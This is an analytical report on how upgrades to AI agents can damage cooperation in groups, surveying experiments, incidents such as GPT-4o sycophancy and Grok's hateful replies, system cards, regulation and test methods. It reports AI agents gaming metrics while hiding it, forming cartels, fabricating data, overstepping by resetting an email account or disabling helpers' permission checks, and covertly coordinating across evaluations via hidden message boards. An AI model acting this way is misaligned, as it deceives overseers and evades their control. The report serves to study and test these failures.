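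In some episodes, a Mythos agent first locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. A tester who recorded only how each episode ended would miss an hour in which two owners' agents could not work. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action sooner, and argues that coordination does not follow naturally from greater intelligence. Its figures are more encouraging than that conclusion, since the newest model in this comparison was by far the most likely to make peace.

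A truce may not give the owners what they wanted, either. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their owners had set. In one tournament, the agent writing in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured its own version, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". At least two of the three owners had to be disappointed, but in the tournaments the agents decided which two. Anthropic's count does not distinguish this outcome from a truce in which the agents stopped and asked a person.

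## Reports from deployed systems

Anthropic and Andon Labs could give two releases the same task because they controlled the whole setting. Companies rarely publish such comparisons for systems already in public use. Outsiders mostly hear about a bad upgrade when it fails so visibly that someone has to explain it. These explanations cover few cases, but some describe the checks a company relied on and what those checks missed.

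### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too eager to please, flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI's staff monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend and had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

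The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI often tests such changes separately, merges them into one model and then evaluates that model. The updated model did well on most standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement, and it trusted the users' response over the testers' unease.

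OpenAI trains its models to raise scores called reward signals, which measure different things, such as correctness, safety or whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless individually can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With 80 percent of the weight on the main signal and 20 percent on users' approval, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.66. Now suppose three separate changes each move 10 percentage points of weight to users' approval. The honest answer still scores higher after any one change (0.78 to 0.69) or any two (0.74 to 0.72). After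 all three, the flattering answer scores higher (0.75 to 0.70), so a team that tested the changes only singly and in pairs would have missed the problem.

OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy, even though its published principles for the model already discouraged the behaviour.

The cause is only partly established. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment", and its account describes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. OpenAI says that user memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from the same week, attributes the flattery to short-term feedback and says the company did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

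This case involves one agent and its users, so it is not a social regression between agents, but it does suggest that a partner's approval is a poor choice for W. If agents rated each other after every deal, the agent that gave way most easily might get the best ratings, and a tester who relied on those ratings would mistake this for an improvement.

### A bot that copied the tone of a thread

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed code that Grok depended on, which unexpectedly brought back retired instructions. By the next morning, Grok was posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

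Willison (2025) quotes the part of the statement in which xAI blames three lines of instructions. One was to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect it in the reply, another was to write engaging, humanlike replies, and the third was not to worry about offending the politically correct. Under these instructions, Grok prioritized matching the earlier posts in a thread over following its own standards. If users had already steered the thread towards hate speech, Grok reinforced it. PolitiFact quotes Musk as saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

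xAI says it found these lines through ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. That is a better method than OpenAI reported using, but xAI gave only its conclusions, with no figures. Musk had also promoted a significant improvement to Grok a few days before, so the change on 7 July may not have been the only recent one. The statement, as Engadget quotes it, mentions no checks before release, which leaves it unclear whether a test missed the problem or nobody ran one.

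An agent that copies its partner's tone will do well in any test with polite partners. Grok was copying people, but the same instructions would be riskier between two agents, because after one hostile message neither would have a reason to become less hostile. In the timber example, one sharp complaint about a late delivery could set the tone for every later exchange.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

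Retired code also caused a much costlier failure. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million because of a faulty software update. The software was ordinary trading code with fixed rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure step by step.

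1. Knight's order router, the program that sent orders to the market, once had a function called Power Peg. A yes-or-no flag switched it on. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
2. A counter told Power Peg to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. It reused the old flag to switch on the new code and planned to delete Power Peg.
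4. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Knight required no second person to check, and nobody noticed.
5. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders to the market.

In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

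Knight had a chance to catch the error before the market opened. Its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but these were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. Once trading began, senior employees saw huge positions building up and could not tell where they came from. The technical team then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made matters worse because the flag then triggered Power Peg on those servers too.

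The failed repair is the part of the Knight case that applies best to agents. Knight had restored its earlier software, but incoming orders still used the flag in its new sense. An owner who restores an older agent, a, may have a similar problem if its partners have adapted to the newer one, because the other agents are then no longer the ones in the original W(a, a₂, …, aₙ).

Installing the code in stages did not help either. Knight began the installation on 27 July, but the exchange's programme did not start until 1 August, so Knight probably handled no flagged orders during the early stages.

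The cause of this incident is better established than that of the other two, because the programs followed fixed rules and a regulator reconstructed the sequence of events. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings and agreed to pay $12 million, according to the SEC (2013). But the failure was a botched installation, and it provides little evidence about agents that adapt. The closest parallel is a mixed population in which old and new versions interpret the same message differently. Testing the new code on its own would not have exposed the problem, since the seven servers that had it installed correctly worked as intended.

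### Six agents with email and a command line

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes six language-model agents that ran in a live laboratory environment in February 2026. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. All six ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to messaging, saved memory, scheduled jobs and other tools. The agents could send email, chat on Discord and run commands on their own virtual machines. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them and tried to make them fail.

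They often succeeded. One researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher insisted and approved a drastic option, Ash reset its email account and lost access to its mail. In a milder case, an agent instructed to check email and respond when appropriate answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had said when to stop.

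Some failures involved several agents, including unsafe practices that spread from one to another. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* discusses a case in which two agents correctly rejected a manipulation attempt, but by a poor method. Both relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker might have forged, and both counted their agreement as independent confirmation. A test that recorded only the decision would have passed them.

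Scheduled jobs often failed early in the study, until an upgrade to OpenClaw fixed them on 10 February. Before then, a person often had to notice the failure and restart the job, so most of the seemingly autonomous actions had some human oversight. The fix may have removed an accidental safeguard, but the effect was probably small because the agents rarely scheduled jobs unless their owners told them to.

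Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious failures were possible, not to estimate how common they were. Comparing the number of failures before and after 10 February would show little, because the researchers kept inventing new attacks. The agents also had unrestricted command access, and the set-up went against OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people message an agent directly. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) describes agents that coordinated without permission during security evaluations that year, but these were not cases of an upgrade disturbing an existing group.

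### New arrivals in the AI Village

In the AI Village, which the research project AI Digest has run since April 2025, new models join a group of agents already at work. Each agent has a computer, internet access and a memory that lasts from one task to the next, and the agents talk in a group chat. The organisers set a new goal most weeks, such as selling merchandise or running an event. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the organisers add each new frontier model from a leading provider and rarely remove an old one. The group had grown from 4 agents to 27 by August 2026.

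On the 13th day, the organisers replaced OpenAI's o1 with o3, which AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* calls its "more capable successor". At first o3 helped with a charity fundraiser by making images. Later, when the agents had to organise an event, o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the false belief spread to every agent and that each of them lost more than eight hours to it. The agents ran for two hours a day at that time, so they lost at least four days. The organisers eventually removed o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information for months.

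Of these cases, this one comes closest to an upgrade that disturbed a group of agents, but the causal link is weak. o1 never worked on the event, so nobody knows how the group would have fared with it. The Village also runs only one copy of each model, and that copy's accumulated memory affects what it does. A good solo test could also have caught o3's habit of filling gaps with plausible data and later treating the data as real. The habit did so much damage because the other agents readily agreed with o3. The GPT-4o case is relevant to groups in this respect, because an agent that is too agreeable passes on other agents' mistakes.

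An older model can also cause problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to blame its own misclicks on system faults. Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, describe a week in which it led the agents in documenting 26 supposed bugs. The Village's director told the agents that most of their problems were user error, but normally reliable Claude agents still came to accept the bug reports and stopped attempting tasks they could have done. Kozobarich and Horwitz observed the project from outside and call their account far from rigorous. If they are right, a newer agent's solo score may overstate what it will achieve alongside older ones. The organisers now usually give the strongest model from each leading provider a separate chat room, partly to limit distractions.

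A group can also support a weak member. In 2026 the organisers asked the other agents to help Gemini 2.5 Pro by chatting with it and, when it asked, taking over its computer. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* claims that it recovered in nine minutes. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along when DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to impose a made-up performance measure on the recovering agent.

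Shared memory can turn a small error into a large one. Kozobarich describes how agents promoting a benefits calculator received a polite, probably automated rejection from the charity Heifer International. They recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and repeated that claim in later messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams used the calculator to check the eligibility of over 100 million people. Kozobarich argues that more capable models may be better workers without automatically making better workplaces. Her examples support this as a possibility, but they don't include measurements of how well the models worked or how good the workplaces were.

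### Before-and-after comparisons in the Village

The organisers have repeated one goal, raising money for charity, with newer models. The agents raised about $2,000 in 2025 and $510 in 2026, even though the later models were far more capable. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, rejects the idea that the newer agents were worse fundraisers. In 2025 people could join the chat, help the agents and then donate. By 2026 the chat was for agents only, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer a novelty.

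The newer agents also aimed most of their appeals at other AI agents, which donated little. Claude Opus flooded one small blogging site for agents, writing 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. But the 2025 fundraiser had no Opus agent, so this flooding cannot be counted as a change between versions.

A comparison of communication channels gave a clearer result. When the agents competed at video games, they announced in the group chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the goal without shared information, the agents stuck with whichever game they had tried first. The group chat therefore raised scores, although it spoiled the contest. The organisers also ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 on different software for four months and noticed no major difference in the agent's competence, but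 they did not report whether the group worked better or worse.

In 2025, agents in the Village helped each other, whichever company had made them, even when they were supposed to be competing to sell merchandise. In 2026, they sometimes agree to collaborate and sometimes commit to competing, and *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* reports that the organisers do not know why. The models, group size and instructions had all changed in the meantime.

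### Frequency and cause

These cases show that failures related to social regressions happen outside controlled experiments, and what those failures look like, but none documents a social regression between deployed agents. A tester can use them to design trials with, for example, a partner that confidently asserts a falsehood, a thread that has already turned hostile, or one machine that still runs last month's version.

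Such reports cannot show how often upgrades go wrong. People investigate a chatbot that praises Hitler, but they can mistake a slow rise in prices or in the number of messages per order for normal business variation. Even a company's full list of releases may be too short to estimate the rate. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, apparently including the one it withdrew. If those five were a random sample, one withdrawal would be compatible with a true withdrawal rate from under 1 percent to over 70 percent.

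They also usually cannot show which change was responsible, because several things tend to change at once. The Village may eventually provide better evidence. Its organisers have opened more than a year of transcripts to researchers, who could compare how the existing agents treated each other in the weeks before and after each new model joined. They would have to account for the goals, which also changed nearly every week.

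## What developers test before an upgrade

OpenAI's launch tests missed the flattery in one version of GPT-4o because none of them measured it. Buyers can partly check for such gaps before an upgrade by reading the system cards that developers publish with new models, which describe many of their tests. Anthropic's cards are a useful place to start because several include tests of agents working in groups.

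### Teams of copies

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports two group tasks in which all the agents were copies of Opus 4.8. In BrowseComp, they searched the web for hard-to-find facts. In ProgramBench, they received a compiled program and its documentation and had to write a working copy from scratch.

Anthropic organised the agents in three ways. In one, a coordinator with no search tools of its own assigned parts of the task to helpers and waited for them to finish. In another, three or five equal agents worked at the same time and exchanged messages, and one submitted the answer. In the third, a lead agent worked on the task alongside its helpers.

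A single agent answered 84.3 percent of the BrowseComp questions correctly, a team of five answered 85.4 percent, and a coordinator with helpers answered 88.5 percent. The team of five needed a fifth of the single agent's time. Its lead over the single agent in accuracy is less certain, because it amounts to about 14 of 1,266 questions. If the two sets of answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 44 percent of the time.

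The team was no faster on questions that earlier Claude models had always answered correctly, but about three times as fast on questions those models had usually failed. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a team adds little when a single agent already does well.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published two months later, repeats both tasks with larger teams. Ten agents answered 93.6 percent of the BrowseComp questions, 3.1 points more than the best single agent. In ProgramBench, a team of five reached a 60 percent pass rate on the hidden tests 2.2 times as fast as one agent.

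The table compares these tests with Vending-Bench Arena.

| Test | Agents together | What it measures | Older or rival agents | Comparison with the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, BrowseComp | Team of five, or a coordinator or lead with helpers | Correct answers, time, text used | None | None for teams |
| Opus 4.8, ProgramBench | Team of three, or a lead with helpers | Hidden tests passed, time, text used | None | None for teams |
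| Opus 5, BrowseComp | Team of five or ten, or a lead with helpers | Correct answers, time, cost | None | None for teams |
| Opus 5, ProgramBench | Team of five, or a lead with helpers | Hidden tests passed, time, text used | None | None for teams |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Competing sellers | Profit and conduct | Both | Possible, but the rivals change |

The tests in the cards measure a form of W, because a team's score is a group outcome. But Anthropic compares each team with a single agent running the same model. Finding a social regression requires comparing the team with one running the previous model. Neither card does this, so the tests couldn't show that teams had got worse at these tasks.

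Readers can partly compare the two releases themselves. Every Opus 5 arrangement at least matched the best single agent's 90.5 percent on BrowseComp, so a team of five improved by at least five points between the releases. This is some evidence that shared searching did not regress. Readers can't make the same comparison on ProgramBench, because the team grew from three agents to five. Anthropic tested the Opus 5 teams in a pre-release configuration without its safety classifiers, and warns that the scores are for comparing the arrangements with each other and do not measure how well the released model performs.

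### What a team score leaves out

Agents of equal rank in these teams could message each other, but Anthropic reports only scores, time, text and cost, so a buyer cannot learn whether the messages were true or whether one agent did most of the work. In Huang and colleagues' map experiment, a card with only the team's score would have made the lying agent look like a good partner.

According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinator helped cause some of them to defer to other agents during an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face. An agent that readily accepts direction may do well on team tasks but also be easier for a stranger's agent to mislead. Developers cannot check this conjecture with a test in which every agent has the same owner and goal.

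The results are also specific to the settings tested. Anthropic ran the Opus 4.8 teams at maximum reasoning effort, although the same model had made more money at a lower setting when running a simulated shop. In the coordinator arrangement, each helper had a context window of 200,000 tokens and never summarised its history, whereas the coordinator's software began summarising at 100,000 tokens. A customer who changes these memory settings is running a group of agents that Anthropic did not test.

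### Conduct, one model at a time

Anthropic tests conduct mainly through an automated audit that scores one model's behaviour in simulated situations. It compares releases on this audit and reports when the newer one does worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression from Opus 5 in overall misaligned behaviour. Mythos 5.1 is also somewhat more likely to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. This matters for agents that deal with outsiders, because a forged claim of authority is a common way to cheat an agent.

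Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 likewise reports that in longer conversations the model handled requests about surveillance and influence operations worse than Opus 5 did. Anthropic therefore already compares new models with old ones and publishes unfavorable results, but it has not done this for the group tests in the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cards.

Monitoring of Anthropic's own use showed that, in very rare cases, Mythos 5.1 started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. An evaluator who watched only the first agent's final answer could miss this.

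Anthropic also measured group behavior in the experiments on shared code, hidden facts and conflicting orders described earlier. But it published those results as separate research in August, after several of the models were in use. A buyer who read only the cards would not have known how differently the models handled conflict.

### The claim that only one group test exists

System cards contain few multi-agent evaluations. In August 2026 Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, counted only Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the Opus 5 card. That count omits similar tests reported in the Opus 4.8 card in May, and the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes another from November 2025. In that test, Opus 4.5 coordinated a search by agents running Opus or the smaller models Sonnet and Haiku. The test mixed models, but they all came from one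 company and worked for one owner.

More importantly, Anderson argues that current evaluations do not measure how groups of agents tend to behave. The earlier tests do not contradict this, because they too measured whether a team completed its task. Judging by these cards, the Arena was the only published release test of how agents treat others with different interests.

Even the Arena may not stay in the system cards. The Opus 4.8 card has a section on Andon Labs' external testing, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes Vending-Bench results. Neither Andon Labs nor Vending-Bench appears in the contents lists for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Andon Labs ran the Arena with Opus 5, but the results appeared five days after the card, so a company that upgraded on the day of release would have learned about the cartels only afterwards.

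The Opus 5 card had two group tasks, but the contents list for the next card, Fable 5.1, includes only one, ProgramBench. In November, however, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) used the heading "The Anti-Swarm" for part of the new card's alignment chapter. Anthropic reports conduct in that chapter, whereas its earlier team tests appeared under capabilities.

If that part reports how agents behaved in a group, Anderson's claim is out of date. The heading alone doesn't show that it does, because the wording is Mowshowitz's and could also describe a test of how one agent responds to a simulated invitation to join a swarm. Nor does the heading show whether Anthropic compared Fable 5.2 with an earlier release in the same group.

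All these cards come from Anthropic, and Anderson's claim was about system cards in general. A single card from OpenAI or Google that reported how its agents treated each other would be another counterexample. Anthropic's practice is no evidence about whether OpenAI tested groups of agents running GPT-6.2 Astra, whether Google did so with Gemini 4, or what makers of open-weight models do. Anyone can also retrain an open-weight model and release the result without the original maker's tests.

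Developers may also run tests that their cards omit. The August experiments show that Anthropic was testing groups in ways its cards did not describe. Other developers may do the same and publish nothing, as telephone companies did with their methods for finding feature interactions. Published cards therefore show what a buyer can check before an upgrade, but not everything the developer knows.

### Solo tests that were not solo

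Some tests that developers intended for single agents accidentally became group tests. Anderson describes security evaluations, meant to be independent, in which OpenAI agents used file names in a package manager (a system for distributing software) as a hidden message board. Some agents used attack methods that others had posted. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again.

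The UK AI Security Institute found a similar problem with Mythos 5. Copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs, and used accounts that other agents had created.

Contact between copies of an agent during a solo test undermines the measurement of solo skill, S. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one at solving problems by itself, but is better at finding notes that other copies have left. Its test score rises, and the evaluator concludes that the model has become more skilful. Borrowed answers could even hide a loss of skill. Evaluators therefore need to confirm that a solo test isolated the agent before using its score to decide whether a social regression occurred.

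The OpenAI incident does not show how often this happens. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for those evaluations and used models with weakened refusals. The agents also seem to have found the board mostly when they were already looking for ways to cheat. Outside investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote.

### When a developer must look again

Developers normally run new tests when they release a new model, but they may not when they upgrade its memory, tools or reasoning, because the model keeps its name and they don't publish a new model card. Whether they retest after such a change depends on their safety policies and the rules they have agreed to follow.

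Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release and, on a separate schedule, a Risk Report covering all its models. It must also publish a risk analysis of any new model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The analysis is optional in other cases.

This rule compares a new model with the most capable ones Anthropic has analysed, not with the model a customer is about to replace. Anthropic judged Opus 4.8 more capable than Opus 4.7 but less capable than Mythos Preview, so Opus 4.8 did not advance the company's capability frontier. Yet it was much easier for fraudulent wholesalers to cheat than Opus 4.7.

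New evidence can also change an assessment. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations rather than any particular new ability.

Some earlier company policies included triggers that a series of small changes could set off. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Such schedules do not depend on anyone recognising that a particular tool or memory setting matters. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework instead covered significant new features, but only if they meant the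 existing safety reports no longer reasonably applied.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more explicit about changes to an existing model. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework explains how the company meets the code and a similar law in California.

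A developer that signs the code must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts such a model on the market. It must update its report on the model if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example in the code is a material change in what the model can do, how it tends to behave or what it can access. Such a change may come from further training, additional tools or more inference compute (the computation a model uses to produce an answer). Another is a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems.

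If the developer makes the change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before offering the change to customers. The code also lists collusion, failed coordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies a developer should consider when looking for risks. So a new messaging tool that made sellers' agents more likely to form cartels could, in principle, lead to a new assessment.

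The word "material" limits this duty to changes that undermine the argument that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Systemic risks concern large-scale harm, and every signatory must assess four of them: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A rise in timber prices, or a run of failed orders between a few companies, would probably not trigger the duty.

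The table applies Anthropic's rule for publishing a risk analysis, and the code, to upgrades that leave the model itself unchanged.

| Upgrade | Anthropic's rule | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adds a tool | Not named | Named, if material |
| Developer allows more reasoning | Not named | Named through inference compute, if material |
| Developer extends memory | Not named | Not named, but could count as a change in abilities or access |
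| Customer adds a tool or extends memory | Not named | Could count as a changed integration, if material |

The most direct experimental evidence of an upgrade harming cooperation concerns memory, which is also the upgrade these rules cover least clearly. A developer could reasonably treat a longer memory as a convenience for users and never ask whether the change was material.

The last row describes the furniture maker, which has signed no code. When it lets its purchasing agent see every past order, the company changes neither the model nor the service it buys from the developer. The developer may never learn of the change, and no rule like the one for carmakers' software updates applies to it.

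A new assessment might not help the furniture maker anyway, because the developer would look for catastrophic risks, and an agent that complains too much about late deliveries could pose none. The company has to run the old and new versions with other agents itself to find out whether the longer order history will damage its dealings with suppliers.

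## Test methods for groups of agents

In regression testing, software developers rerun old tests after every change to check that the change has not broken anything that used to work. A large program may have more tests than there is time to run, so developers often select only those the change could affect. For example, if a programmer edits the code that calculates discounts, a tool can list the tests that run that code, and the developers skip the others.

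Agents break three assumptions behind regression testing: that a test gives the same result every time until somebody changes the software, that the tester knows the right result, and that the tester can trace which tests a change might affect.

An unchanged agent can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore tests whether an agent passes often enough, and adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to tell.

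There is also no correct price for timber or correct number of complaints. Testers can instead use metamorphic testing, one of the methods that *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends building on. It checks whether results relate to each other as they should, so testers don't need a known answer for each one. For example, if two suppliers swap names but not offers, the buying agent should still choose the same offer, now under the other supplier's name. The definition of a social regression similarly compares W before and after an upgrade, so nobody has to know the best possible W.

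The hardest assumption to replace is that testers can trace which behavior a change will affect. A new model can change any response, so no test is safe to skip. In a group, the effects also reach agents that nobody has changed. Upgrading the furniture maker's buying agent led the suppliers' agents to raise their opening prices, which testers could not have predicted from a list of the buying agent's components.

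Recording an agent's run can make tests somewhat more repeatable. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records a run, then replays chosen parts of it while the rest runs live with new code. Tests built from six recorded failures failed with faulty code and passed with sound code every time, but the benchmark used a simulated language model.

In a group test, the kind of test depends on which messages are replayed. If the tester replays all the supplier's messages, it is a solo test. If the tester replays the first 50 messages of a real dispute and then lets both agents continue live, it is an interaction test with a realistic beginning. However, the old version helped create that dispute, and the new version might never have got into it.

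### What updates to single models showed

A new version can make new mistakes even if it makes fewer overall. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and the negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that flip this way. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Both were 78.3 percent accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4 percent of the images. If each classifier were right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would break 5.2 percent of cases and fix another 5.2 percent.

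New mistakes are especially harmful when someone has learned to rely on the old version. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied whether updates stay compatible with users' experience of the earlier system. They found that standard training did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks, so they proposed a method that penalises new errors. A supplier's agent with a long memory resembles such a user because it has learned what to expect from the old buying agent.

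Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, had five OpenAI models, of the kind companies rent over the internet, label comments as toxic or not, using four prompts and two sets of comments. They treated every pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8 percent of the comparisons. In 88 percent of the comparisons where accuracy rose, the newer model still mislabelled at least one comment that the older one had labelled correctly.

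The losses were concentrated in certain kinds of cases. In one set, toxic discussions made up only 42.5 percent of the cases but 90 percent of the negative flips. Ma, Yang and Kästner therefore recommend testing slices, which are groups of similar cases, because results on single cases are too erratic and an overall average hides too much. The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. One update lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with the simplest prompt but raised it by 4.1 points with a prompt that included two examples. A test result applies to a model together with its instructions, so a buyer cannot assume that the maker's results will hold for its own agent.

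These models are several years old, but later studies found the same kind of problem. *ReCatcher* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was up to 50 percent worse than GPT-3.5-turbo at including the necessary imports and declarations in its code. In a small manual check of several Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some changed their output format in ways that would break the software receiving it. In one case, a database function passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The paper suggests a silent change to the service as a possible cause, but a single failure could also be chance.

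Methods for choosing and repeating such tests have also improved. *CASPER* (2026) automates the choice of slices. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a frozen set of tests and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompts or the main documents change. If an agent deals with outsiders, the tests also need to be rerun when those outsiders upgrade their agents, because a supplier's upgrade can change the buyer's results.

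Counting negative flips works poorly for groups of agents because their results vary from run to run. Suppose a deal succeeds 80 percent of the time with either version. If the tester runs each scenario once per version, about 16 percent of the scenarios will succeed with the old version and fail with the new one by chance alone. Comparing success rates within slices, such as kinds of partner, works better. If a new version does 5 points better with four of five equally common kinds of partner and 20 points worse with the fifth, the overall average stays the same despite a serious problem with the fifth.

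### Choosing configurations

Groups can differ in their models, memory limits, tools, channels and number of members, and nobody can test every combination. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, illustrates the solution, a covering array, with a word processor that has ten on/off options, such as bold and underline. The options allow 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests are enough to include every combination of settings for any three options.

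So few tests are enough because each one sets all ten options at once. There are 120 ways to choose three options out of ten, and each trio has eight combinations of on and off, which makes 960 combinations to cover. A single test covers 120 of them, one for each trio. Eight tests would do if none of them overlapped, but some overlap is unavoidable.

The number of tests rises slowly with the number of settings and quickly with the size of the combinations covered. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008) needed 444 tests to cover every three-way combination of 20 settings with five values each. Covering every four-way combination took 3,019 tests, and adding ten settings raised that to 3,749.

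Whether a small array is enough depends on how many settings must coincide to cause a failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with records from other software. The table, from the 2010 guide, gives the percentage of failures that a tester could trigger with at most the stated number of settings.

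| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, still says the evidence shows that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors. The medical figures may be too favourable, since only 109 of 342 recalls included enough detail to count the conditions, and complicated failures are probably harder to describe. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests image classifiers and similar systems, also assumes that failures involve a small number of factors.

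An experiment described earlier shows how a small array can fail with agents. In Liu and colleagues' public goods game, each of three Llama-4-Scout agents had either a short or a long memory. Four tests cover every combination of memory lengths for any two of the agents.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | Short | 82.6% |
| Short | Long | Long | 90.1% |
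| Long | Short | Long | 90.1% |
| Long | Long | Short | 90.1% |

Contributions fell to 45.8 percent in the group where all three agents had long memories. The array leaves out that group, and its results make longer memory look harmless or even helpful. Since a complete rollout gives every agent the upgrade, a tester should test that configuration even if the array omits it.

### Settings and dynamics

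Even an array with every combination of settings would cover only a group's starting conditions. With identical settings, one run can settle into steady cooperation and another into endless retaliation. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warned in 2004 that their method might work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and a negotiation is a sequence of events.

The NIST guide also describes arrays that cover the possible orders of events. These help when the tester can impose the order, for example by unplugging a device before or after saving a file. In a negotiation, the agents produce the events themselves. A tester can make a supplier's delivery late in the third week, but cannot decide how the two agents will be treating each other by then.

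A covering array is therefore useful for choosing which groups to run. But each group needs many runs, and each run has to be long enough for slow damage to appear, as in Liu and colleagues' trust game.

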